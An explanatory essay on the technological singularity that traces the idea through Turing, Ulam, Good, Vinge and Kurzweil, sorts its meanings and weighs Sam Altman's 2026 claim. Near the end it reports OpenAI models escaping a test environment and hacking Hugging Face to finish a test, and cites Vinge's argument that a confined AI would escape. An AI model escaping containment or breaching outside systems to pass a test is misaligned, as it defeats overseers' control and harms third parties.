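# The technological singularity as a forecast: machines that outsmart humans and communicate directly with each other

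## The prediction and the background it needs

The technological singularity is a predicted transition after which people can no longer predict or control how human affairs change, usually because machines have become more intelligent than humans. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), a news story about the head of the AI company OpenAI, describes it as a hypothetical turning point after which AI moves too fast for people to understand or control, with no agreed threshold or set date. The novelist Vernor Vinge said in a 1995 magazine interview, reproduced by Elon University, that once people can make machines as smart as themselves, smarter ones will soon follow, and nobody can know anything about what comes after. Other versions give dates. The publisher's summary of a book by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, puts AI above human intelligence by the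 end of the 2020s, far above it during the 2030s, and directly connected to human brains by 2045.

In a common form of the prediction, the machines will also exchange knowledge directly, without using human language, and act together.

### Five claims in one prediction

Taken apart, the popular version contains these claims:

- Machines will surpass humans in intellectual ability.
- Machines will improve themselves, or build their own successors, so that each generation speeds up the next.
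- Machines will communicate directly, passing internal data to each other instead of sentences.
- Machines will act together.
- The change will come by a particular date.

Each of these could come true without the others, though people tend to hear them as one story. Machines could surpass humans without improving themselves. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes four routes from human-level machines to far superhuman ones: more computing power and data for present methods, new methods, large groups of AI systems working together, and AI that improves AI. The routes can run in parallel, but only the last needs a self-improvement loop. Human engineers could in principle design every machine up to and including the one that surpasses them.

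A machine that improves itself without surpassing humans is just as conceivable, because its gains can run out. Genewein and colleagues note that repeated self-improvement often reaches a plateau. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself and levelled off far above the best human players. A self-improving system in another field might level off below the best humans in that field.

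Machines don't need to be very intelligent to communicate directly. Two very limited programs can exchange internal numbers, while a highly intelligent one might use plain English instead. Communication also doesn't determine whether machines act together. Stock traders exchange information all day while competing with each other, and drivers keep to the same side of the road without ever having spoken. Genewein and colleagues describe two forms that very advanced AI could take. One is a collective of nearly uniform members that share whatever they learn and cooperate closely. The other is a population of very different systems that organise themselves through something like market competition.

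The predicted date could be right for only part of the forecast. AI could surpass human ability in 2030, as predicted, but never form a common front, or everything could happen forty years late.

### Models, weights, copies and agents

Most of the AI in this debate is a trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by a large international group of researchers, explains how developers make one. The model is a network of simple processing units in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, which is a number called a weight.

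Training sets the weights, which store what the model learns. A very simple model might have a single weight, which starts at 2, and multiply any input by that weight. The training program gives it the input 3, for which the right answer is 9. The model returns 6, which is too low, so the program raises the weight slightly, say to 2.1, and moves on to the next example. After enough examples of the same pattern, the weight settles near 3, although no programmer entered that value. A large model goes through this cycle with billions of weights or more. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and uses billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine the model in further rounds, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

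The product people use usually includes more than the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

Since weights are numbers in a file, anyone who holds the file can copy it exactly. Genewein and colleagues stress that a system's stored memories can be copied too. An operator can back up an AI, pause it, move it to a faster computer, or start a thousand copies in an afternoon. Two copies begin identical but then have different experiences. If one spends the day on tax forms and the other repairs a database, each will hold its own notes, but the weights of both normally stay the same. The day's experience changes the weights only if someone runs more training. With identical copies, developers can average the weight adjustments derived from each copy's experience and apply the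 average to every copy, which can't be done with people.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) puts these open-weight models roughly 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. It also points out that publication is irreversible because nobody can recall all the copies.

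An agent is an AI model set up to use tools to pursue a task over many steps. The user states a goal, and the model proposes a first step, such as opening a web page or running code. Software around the model carries out the step and feeds back the result. The model then proposes the next step, and this repeats until the task is done or the agent gets stuck. Casper and colleagues identify this ability to act on the surroundings as the important difference from earlier generative AI. One model can drive any number of agents at once, so "a thousand agents" may mean a thousand different systems or one model running a thousand times. This distinction matters a good deal to whether such a group would act together.

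### Human-level and beyond

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs at about human level across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) warns that writers often use the two terms interchangeably. Definitions by Genewein and colleagues show how far apart they are. Their AGI does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, so they cannot win by building a superintelligence first. AlphaGo outplays every human at the board game Go, but it is neither AGI nor superintelligence because it does nothing else.

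Even AGI has no single definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, reviews eight definitions in use. One requires performing most economically valuable work at human level or above. A stricter one requires parity with the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another requires social and economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, with no test of ability.

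The usual definitions don't require consciousness. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Morris and colleagues, who reviewed nine definitions and case studies of AGI and concluded that AGI depends on what a system can do, not how it does it or whether it feels anything. A system can also meet the definition without being released, since a company may hold back a capable machine for legal or safety reasons.

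### Four curves that start alike

Much of the argument about the singularity is about the shape of a growth curve, and the different shapes are hard to tell apart early on. In the table below, four quantities start at 1 and reach 1.10 after a year. The linear one adds 0.1 every year, while the exponential one grows by 10 per cent. The logistic one starts almost like the exponential but slows as it approaches a ceiling, here 10. The hyperbolic one is 11 divided by the number of years left until year 11.

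| Year | Linear | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.61 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.44 | 2.59 | 11.00 |
| 11 | 2.10 | 2.64 | 2.85 | infinite |
| 40 | 5.00 | 8.87 | 45.26 | no value |

After two years, the highest and lowest figures differ by less than 2 per cent, well within the error of most measurements of technology. The exponential and logistic curves are still close after ten years, but by year 40 the exponential is five times the logistic. The exponential quantity keeps doubling every 7.3 years. The hyperbolic one takes 5.5 years to double, then 2.75, then under 1.4, and the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit in before year 11.

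Real technologies have followed several of these shapes, as examples cited by Bengio and colleagues show. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Computing power on chips doubled roughly every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020.

The best-documented exponential growth in AI is in its inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of the algorithms 3 times. These multiply to 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". How ability responds to that increase is much less certain. If each fixed gain in ability requires ten times more compute than the last, ability grows linearly. If ability is proportional to compute,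 it grows exponentially too. A self-improvement loop could in theory make the growth hyperbolic. Only hyperbolic growth would produce a singularity in the mathematical sense, though Genewein and colleagues observe that people now use the word for any very rapid take-off. They add that friction in finite systems usually bends such a curve into an S long before it reaches infinity. Nobody knows when this would happen for AI research done by AI.

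### What counts as a forecast

A forecast is a claim that a stated event will happen by a stated date, with a probability attached. An example is "There is a 60 per cent chance that an AI will pass this test by the end of 2030", because anybody can check on the first day of 2031 whether an AI has passed. "Machines will outsmart us" is not yet a forecast, because it gives no date or probability.

Forecasters often summarize their views with a median date, the date by which they think the event is 50 per cent likely to have happened. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2080. The median date is 2040, and the range from 2030 to 2080 covers the middle 80 per cent of the probability. The range is lopsided, as it often is with technology, and the median alone doesn't show that. The median leaves out even more when growth may be exponential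 or hyperbolic, because small differences in the growth rate then produce enormous differences in outcome. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a mean or median is much use for decisions in such a case.

Forecasts must also refer to the same event to be comparable. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site with an easier test for AGI, the median was about 2033 in early 2026. To explain such gaps, Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: when a capable system first exists, when people use it widely, and when its effects on society become measurable. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

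Experts can also disagree about a well-defined event. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025, one quarter of a panel gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30 per cent.

A scenario, unlike a forecast, describes one way events might go, in enough detail for planners to test their plans against it, and needs no probability. The British government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* says its scenarios "are not predictions." Its successor, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), offers five, which it calls "plausible and stretching". The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Bengio and colleagues, who reprint them, call all four plausible, which would be contradictory if each were a confident forecast.

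The possibility argument is weaker still, because it tries to show only that nothing known rules out an outcome. Genewein and colleagues make this kind of argument when they write that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out". Such a statement can justify research or precautions, but it gives no date or odds and doesn't show that the outcome is probable.

Probabilities matter even more when a prediction has several parts. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 70 per cent likely that machines will surpass humans by 2045, and gives the same odds for self-improvement, direct communication and joint action by then. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 24 per cent. If either all four happened or none did, it would be 70 per cent. They are presumably related to some degree, since a machine that outsmarts its designers should be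 able to help design the next one, but the forecaster still has to estimate how closely.

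## Where the word came from and what it has meant

Some of the claims that make up the prediction are older than the use of the word "singularity" for it. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, made two of them in his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He gave it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester in which a panel debated a guest's talk.

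### A radio talk and an obituary

Turing began his talk with the commonplace "You cannot make a machine to think for you", which he set out to question. Much of the talk is about how a machine might learn from experience. He suggested giving its teacher two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. At the end, he argued that if thinking machines are possible, they would probably soon surpass human abilities, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*.

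The idea of machines talking to each other is therefore as old as the idea of machines surpassing humans, and Turing thought the first would be part of the reason for the second. But he imagined them conversing as people do, and his argument doesn't require them to exchange internal data. They improve through discussion, like members of a good debating society, rather than by designing their successors. Turing also gave no date for when machines would pull ahead.

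The word came from an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on some of the first electronic computers and died in February 1957. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, a friend of 25 years, wrote it as a long memoir for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in how people live. He writes that these seemed to be leading up to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam then moves on to von Neumann's sense of humour without developing the idea.

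Much later writing rests on that one sentence. Ulam doesn't date the conversation or make clear which of the two men came up with the phrase, and the sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines. The memoir also gives some reason not to rely too heavily on von Neumann's predictions. Ulam found most of his guesses about the Second World War amazingly accurate, but after the war von Neumann thought an almost immediate calamity was extremely likely, and it never came.

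"Essential singularity" is a technical term that both men would have known. In the mathematics of complex numbers, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/z has a simple kind, called a pole, at zero, where its size grows without limit from whichever direction z approaches. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at zero. As z approaches along the positive numbers, the value grows towards infinity. Along the negative numbers it shrinks to zero, and along the imaginary axis it stays the same size but rotates faster and faster. An essential singularity is therefore a point near which a function behaves erratically, rather than one where it simply becomes infinite. Ulam may have meant the term in this sense, or he may only have liked the sound of it.

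### Good's last invention

The statistician I. J. Good contributed the idea of the feedback loop in his 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". In a note reproduced in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*, Good traces the paper to talks in October 1962 and January 1963, with a first draft that April.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as reprinted on the website organism.earth. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, he wrote, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

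Good's definition covers "all the intellectual activities", so a machine that beat everyone at everything except, say, writing jokes would fail. But the machine only has to beat one person at a time. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard, because their superintelligence has to beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts. The difference matters to Good's argument because teams design computers, and a machine that outdoes every individual engineer might still not outdo a company full of them.

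Quotations of the passage often stop at the "last invention", as the one on organism.earth does, and leave out Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Without that condition, the passage reads like a promise and omits an unsolved problem. Good opens the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and expected it to transform society in unimaginable ways. The passage doesn't include a growth curve, give a speed for the explosion, or use the word "singularity".

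### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a novelist who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University, recalled in a 2001 interview that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982 (quoted in the SF Dictionary entry *Singularity*). Vinge reasoned that what came after human-level machines would be in some sense unknowable, because the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

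Vinge then wrote about 900 words on it for the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the piece "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." It predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a point nobody can see past. Vinge compares this point to the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. Much of the piece is about a practical difficulty for novelists. Vinge complains that a writer who wants to set a story more than a century ahead has to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

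The full argument came ten years later, at a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicts the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after. Vinge lists four ways it could happen:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, could wake up as a superhuman entity.
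- The link between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists could improve the human brain.

Only the first of these is AI in the usual sense. In the second and third, people are part of the superhuman intelligence, and the fourth requires no machine. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building an artificial one, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems, and he suggested projects such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. In the NASA version, he wrote that the Internet may "run us into the Singularity before anything else". That remark is missing from *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly changed version he published in the *Whole Earth Review*. Popular retellings have mostly kept only the first route.

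Vinge uses an analogy to forecast what would follow the first superhuman mind. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the world. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster than humans would open the same kind of gap between themselves and us. They would also have no reason to stop at their own level, so they would create more intelligent entities on a shorter time scale. Vinge calls the result "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and names it a singularity because the old models no longer work at that point. The analogy can make such a change easier to imagine, but it can't show that the jump from humans to these minds would be as big as the jump from animals to humans.

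Vinge, who gave the term its present use, found Ulam's sentence, the best-known early example, while looking for precursors, and saw at once that it described a different idea. He writes that von Neumann appears to have been thinking of "normal progress", not superhuman intellect. "For me," Vinge writes, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

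The essay also describes how the singularity might fail to happen. Single neurons may compute far more than people think, or it may be impossible to automate the design of ever more complex hardware. Vinge wrote that computing power would then start to level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever wake up. The result might feel like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress. If the singularity is possible, however, Vinge was sure it would happen, because every advance in automation gives its owner a military or commercial advantage, and a ban would only let somebody else get there first.

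### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the word famous. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs*, describes the singularity as "a future period" in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Such a period could last decades, while the event Vinge described in his 1993 essay might take "the blink of an eye."

Kurzweil also gives a different main cause, the exponential improvement of technology. In his account, the singularity is the stage at which the curve of that improvement has become nearly vertical. Machines surpass humans on the way, but they also merge with them until there is no distinction between the two. Kurzweil writes that the curve looks like a rupture to people who have not enhanced themselves, but that enhanced people can keep up.

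The third part of the popular story is direct communication between machines. Turing imagined machines that converse, but later writers described machines that would not need to. Vinge expected superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows. According to Kurzweil, perhaps the most important advantage of machines is that they can share knowledge at extremely high speed, while people have to use language. He says a million machines can pool their memories, become one and then separate again.

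Kurzweil also quotes von Neumann, but he replaces the words about a conversation and about changes in the mode of human life with ellipses. What remains reads like a statement by von Neumann about technology alone. Kurzweil then credits him with the observation that human progress is exponential, though Ulam's phrase "ever accelerating" would fit many other curves as well. Kurzweil's quotation from Good also ends before the condition about docility.

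An exponential curve has no "knee", Kurzweil's term for the place where slow growth becomes explosive. Its percentage growth rate is the same everywhere, and the bend on the graph moves with the scale of the axes. Anyone who redraws the graph a few decades later will find the bend a few decades later, with today on the flat part. In Kurzweil's own parable, lily pads on a lake double every few days, and the owner goes on holiday while they cover less than 1 per cent of the water. Seven doublings later they have covered it all and the fish are dead. The disaster has a definite date because the lake has a definite size. To date a singularity in the same way, one has to say what corresponds to the size of the lake, and "human life will be irreversibly transformed" doesn't quite do that.

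### Four meanings

By the early 2000s, "singularity" had several meanings, and two attempts to sort them out are still useful. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009), a survey from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, collected nine meanings from the literature.

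| Meaning | What happens | Holders Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it | Kurzweil, Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the next round of technology | Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Superintelligence | Smarter-than-human minds appear | Singularity Institute |
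| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee what comes next | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society moves to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow | Extropian FAQ, Modis |
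| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Few, if any |

Sandberg thinks most meanings of "singularity" fall into three groups, which are close to Yudkowsky's schools: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The infinite kind of singularity needs its own category, because the word suggests infinity and critics often attack that idea.

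The core claim of **accelerating change** is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Few people would dispute that change is faster today than it was 5,000 years ago. The strong form adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

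The **prediction horizon** is Vinge's sense of the word, and Yudkowsky regards it as the original one. Its core claim is that smarter-than-human minds would make the future different in kind, and far stranger than better gadgets would make it. The strong form says the future would be absolutely unpredictable, because only a superhuman mind could know what superhuman minds would do. Similarly, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to know where it would move.

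The chess example is weaker than it first seems, because a beginner who can't foresee any of Deep Blue's moves can still foresee that it will win. The programmer Hal Finney made a related point in 1998 on the Extropians email list, where a group of futurists spent part of September debating Vinge's idea. He argued that insects have a crude model of humans that is accurate about the few things that matter to them, in response to the common claim that we would understand posthumans as little as insects understand us. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and fleas and lice have long lived off people. Finney concluded that people might likewise foresee some simple things about minds far beyond their own.

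Vinge replied mildly that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This falls well short of absolute unpredictability. The economist Robin Hanson, who had tried to keep the whole debate on Vinge's concept, gave up at this point, writing that Vinge "seems to just mean 'big changes will come when we get superhumans.'" The complaint is fair. The strong form of the horizon, absolute unpredictability, is probably false, and the weak form is so modest that it could describe the arrival of printing, although Vinge would say that printing never produced anything smarter than humans.

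An **intelligence explosion** depends on Good's loop and does not require a smooth curve or a horizon. In Yudkowsky's strong form, each improvement in intelligence has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each split atom in a nuclear chain reaction has to split more than one other. If the average is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, and the total approaches ten. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings about 117. On this account, minds far above the human level appear before physical limits end the growth.

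That leaves the **mathematical blow-up**, in which a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil explicitly rules it out, saying that growth rates stay finite, though extremely large. Vinge did too, and in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) he explains the word with two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. Sandberg could find only one person who may have believed in a literal infinity, the physicist Frank Tipler, who places it at the collapse of the universe.

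Sandberg says the word "singularity" has led many people to assume that the idea involves a mathematical singularity and to dismiss it as unphysical. This objection applies to almost no one's version of the idea. Some models of population or knowledge do use equations that go to infinity, but Sandberg reads them as signs that the system will change its behaviour before the date when they reach infinity, just as water turns to steam instead of getting ever hotter as a liquid.

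### Where the meanings conflict

Yudkowsky observes that the three core claims support each other, while the three strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. Under the strong horizon claim, this is impossible because it requires guessing what a superhuman mind will do. Under the strong explosion claim, the forecast will be wrong because the curve describes progress by human engineers, who will no longer be doing the work.

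Some arithmetic shows how wrong it would be to assume that computing power will keep doubling at the same rate once machines design the chips. Suppose these new engineers think a million times faster than people, a figure that Vinge and Kurzweil both use. If thinking were the only thing that took time, a doubling that used to take two years would take about 63 seconds. Chips also need factories, which take time to build, so the true figure would be much longer, but there is no reason for it to be two years. Kurzweil nevertheless extends the trend past this point, forecasting that nonbiological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of this century. Yet in the same chapter he says that scientists who were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour. A defender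 could answer that the smooth curve already includes every such speed-up, since each generation of tools has always helped to build the next. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if progress stayed on the same curve after the designers themselves had changed so much.

The idea of an intelligence explosion also conflicts with the idea of a horizon beyond which nothing can be predicted. Anyone who says that self-improving machines will keep improving until they reach physical limits is predicting what superhuman minds will do. If such minds are absolutely unpredictable, they might just as well stop improving after a week.

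Some meanings of the word are compatible, but one can hold without the other. Sandberg turns a sketch of Yudkowsky's into a model without acceleration, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line. If humans range from 95 to 105 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, the machines are worse than every human for more than 42 years. They then cross the whole human range in five years and keep improving at the same pace. Anyone who judged them only by comparison with people would think their intelligence had exploded. In this model, superintelligence appears at a predictable time and without any feedback loop.

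The inflexion point in Sandberg's table almost reverses the usual meaning of the singularity. On this view, technology follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment of fastest growth, after which progress slows. Yudkowsky doesn't count this as a school of thought because it only defines a point and makes no argument. Still, it shows that two people who both say they believe in the singularity may agree on very little. Even Vinge's 1993 essay, as Sandberg notes, uses several of the meanings at once. It opens with acceleration, moves on to minds that make better minds, and ends with a point where our models fail.

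### Announcements that it has arrived

The word's meaning matters most when someone says that the singularity is no longer a forecast, a claim people have made for a long time. Vinge told the Extropians that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought one version, a gentle merging of humanity and its technology, had happened centuries ago. In the same debate, Damien Sullivan posted a message titled "Singularity: been there, done that". He argued that companies and markets are in a sense already superhuman, because they make things that no one person can fully understand, such as a Boeing 747. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "We are now in the early stages of this transition."

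The most prominent announcement in 2026 that the singularity had arrived came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Altman said in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Altman added that people at OpenAI used to talk about this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that it would be "hugely positive". *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi* (Küstür, 2026), a report on a Turkish technology site, places the remark about 17 minutes into a conversation on how to start a company. According to Küstür, Altman described a quiet change, which is very different from the sudden and uncontrolled break of science fiction.

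None of the sentences ABC News quotes from Altman defines the term. ABC News itself defines it as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself and sets off rapid progress that may be hard to control, which is close to an intelligence explosion. It is unclear whether Altman meant the same thing, and whether he is right depends on what he meant.

As a claim about acceleration, the statement is true but not very informative. Küstür reports that, in the programme's description, Altman explains how AI shortens product development and lets small teams do more. The core claim requires only that technology speeds up technology, which was just as true when Ulam and von Neumann talked about it. A stronger claim would have to specify what is accelerating. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that processors had become enormously faster over a century without much change in the growth of the world economy.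 Whether a singularity seems to be under way can therefore depend on whether one looks at processor speed or economic growth.

Kurzweil's version is too vague to judge. It gives no number for "so rapid", and nobody can confirm that a transformation is irreversible while it is still happening.

If Altman meant a feedback loop, whether he was right depends on how strong the loop has to be. In the weakest sense, engineers only have to use AI to build the next AI, and by 2026 the leading laboratories did so every day. In Yudkowsky's strong sense, each improvement has to lead to more than one other of similar size, and Altman gave no figure that would show whether this was happening. Good's sense is stricter still, because it requires a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. No system known to the public in July 2026 did that, so the statement is false in Good's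 sense. The lack of such a system also counts against the statement in Vinge's sense, since Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

On the strong reading, in which the horizon is the point where prediction fails, Altman's other remarks contradict his announcement. He promised that things will be "hugely positive", but someone past that point is in no position to promise this. He also called other companies' visions of the future terrifying and undertook to make sure that they would not come about, which suggests he thinks he can still influence what happens.

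Days before the podcast, OpenAI disclosed an incident that was certainly a failure of control but fell short of Vinge's horizon. Two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the open Internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not intended this, but afterwards it could say what the models had done and that they were after material that would help them complete the test. Vinge's horizon would require behaviour that people could not make sense of even in hindsight, or at least not with the concepts they already had.

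The announcement is false if it refers to a mathematical blow-up, since no measured quantity became infinite that Saturday. It could instead refer to an inflexion point, but that would mean AI progress was at its fastest and would slow down from then on, and the head of a company that sells AI seems unlikely to have wanted to tell listeners that.

Speed is another way to test Altman's claim. Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the whole transition might take less than 100 hours, from a soft one that takes years. A hard takeoff would have finished within days of Altman's announcement, which did not happen. A soft takeoff is much harder to rule out, and Vinge allowed that even its beginning and end might be "a matter of debate". Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*, found experts divided over whether the technology had reached the threshold. They were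 unlikely to agree because Altman had not said which threshold he meant.

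## What it means for machines to outsmart humans

Whether machines have outsmarted humans depends on which activities count and which humans the machines must beat. The best-known definitions differ on these points, so people can look at the same AI in late 2026 and disagree about how close it is to outsmarting humans.

### From "all" to "practically every"

Good's ultraintelligent machine has to outperform any one person at every intellectual activity. That includes imagination, where Good gives people the advantage in a passage on organism.earth, while crediting machines with the advantage "in speed and accuracy for routine calculation."

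The philosopher Nick Bostrom later loosened Good's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), describing a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A machine that was poor at humor would fail Good's test but could pass Bostrom's. But Bostrom's fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that excelled only at calculation and proof would fail both tests.

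Both definitions leave open what being smarter means. Arguing against locking up an AI, Vinge asks readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own home by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would surely escape eventually. Vinge calls this kind of mind, human-like but fast, weakly superhuman, and guesses that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time (three weeks would give it about 57,000 years of thought).

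A strongly superhuman mind would be a different kind of mind, and Vinge admits it is hard to say what it would be like. He imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight, though he allows that a cleverly rewired dog might do better.

The dog example works because speed only multiplies what a mind can already do. Humans may not be in the dog's position. People write down their results, teach them and invent new notation, and with much the same brains they went from the first writing to quantum mechanics in about 5,000 years. A human-like mind with 57,000 years to work might discover a great deal. Nobody knows whether some ideas would be impossible for it to grasp at any speed, but the analogy depends on the assumption that some would be.

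Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms of superintelligence instead of two. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum wiki, *Speed superintelligence*), which is close to Vinge's weak kind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent (EA Forum wiki, *Quality superintelligence*), which is closer to the strong kind. The third form, collective superintelligence, is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform every existing mind or organisation at a wide range of general tasks (EA Forum wiki, *Collective superintelligence*).

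*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, compares the ways of getting smarter to the ways of becoming a better baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. According to the post, Bostrom thinks the differences may not last because each form of superintelligence, though directly good at different tasks, could eventually create the others. For example, a fast mind that lacks a crucial idea could spend its extra centuries building a mind that would have it.

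The distinction still matters for reading models of an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that several recent models only describe AI becoming more efficient at human-level research. Ord calls this a labour explosion, meaning that it produces more research rather than better research.

### Crowds and institutions

Whether a thousand average minds are smarter than one excellent mind depends on the task. Suppose that each of a thousand average mathematicians, working independently, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain proof this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, so the crowd is more likely to find the proof than a brilliant colleague whose chance is 50 per cent. But if the proof depends on an idea that no average mathematician could have, a crowd of any size has no chance of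 finding it.

The crowd also has to recognise the right answer when one of its members finds it. In mathematics this is fairly easy, because checking a proof is usually much less work than finding it. When choosing a research direction, the crowd may produce many proposals but have no way to pick the best.

One commenter under *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances per scientist and found that they fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. This commenter blames organisation, because scientists can't take in most of what their colleagues produce. Another, who worked on graphene, replies that the easy discoveries were gone, and that each of their own experiments had to be far more complicated than the last. The evidence they cite fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it how well a large group of machines would do, especially if each machine could read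 everything the others wrote.

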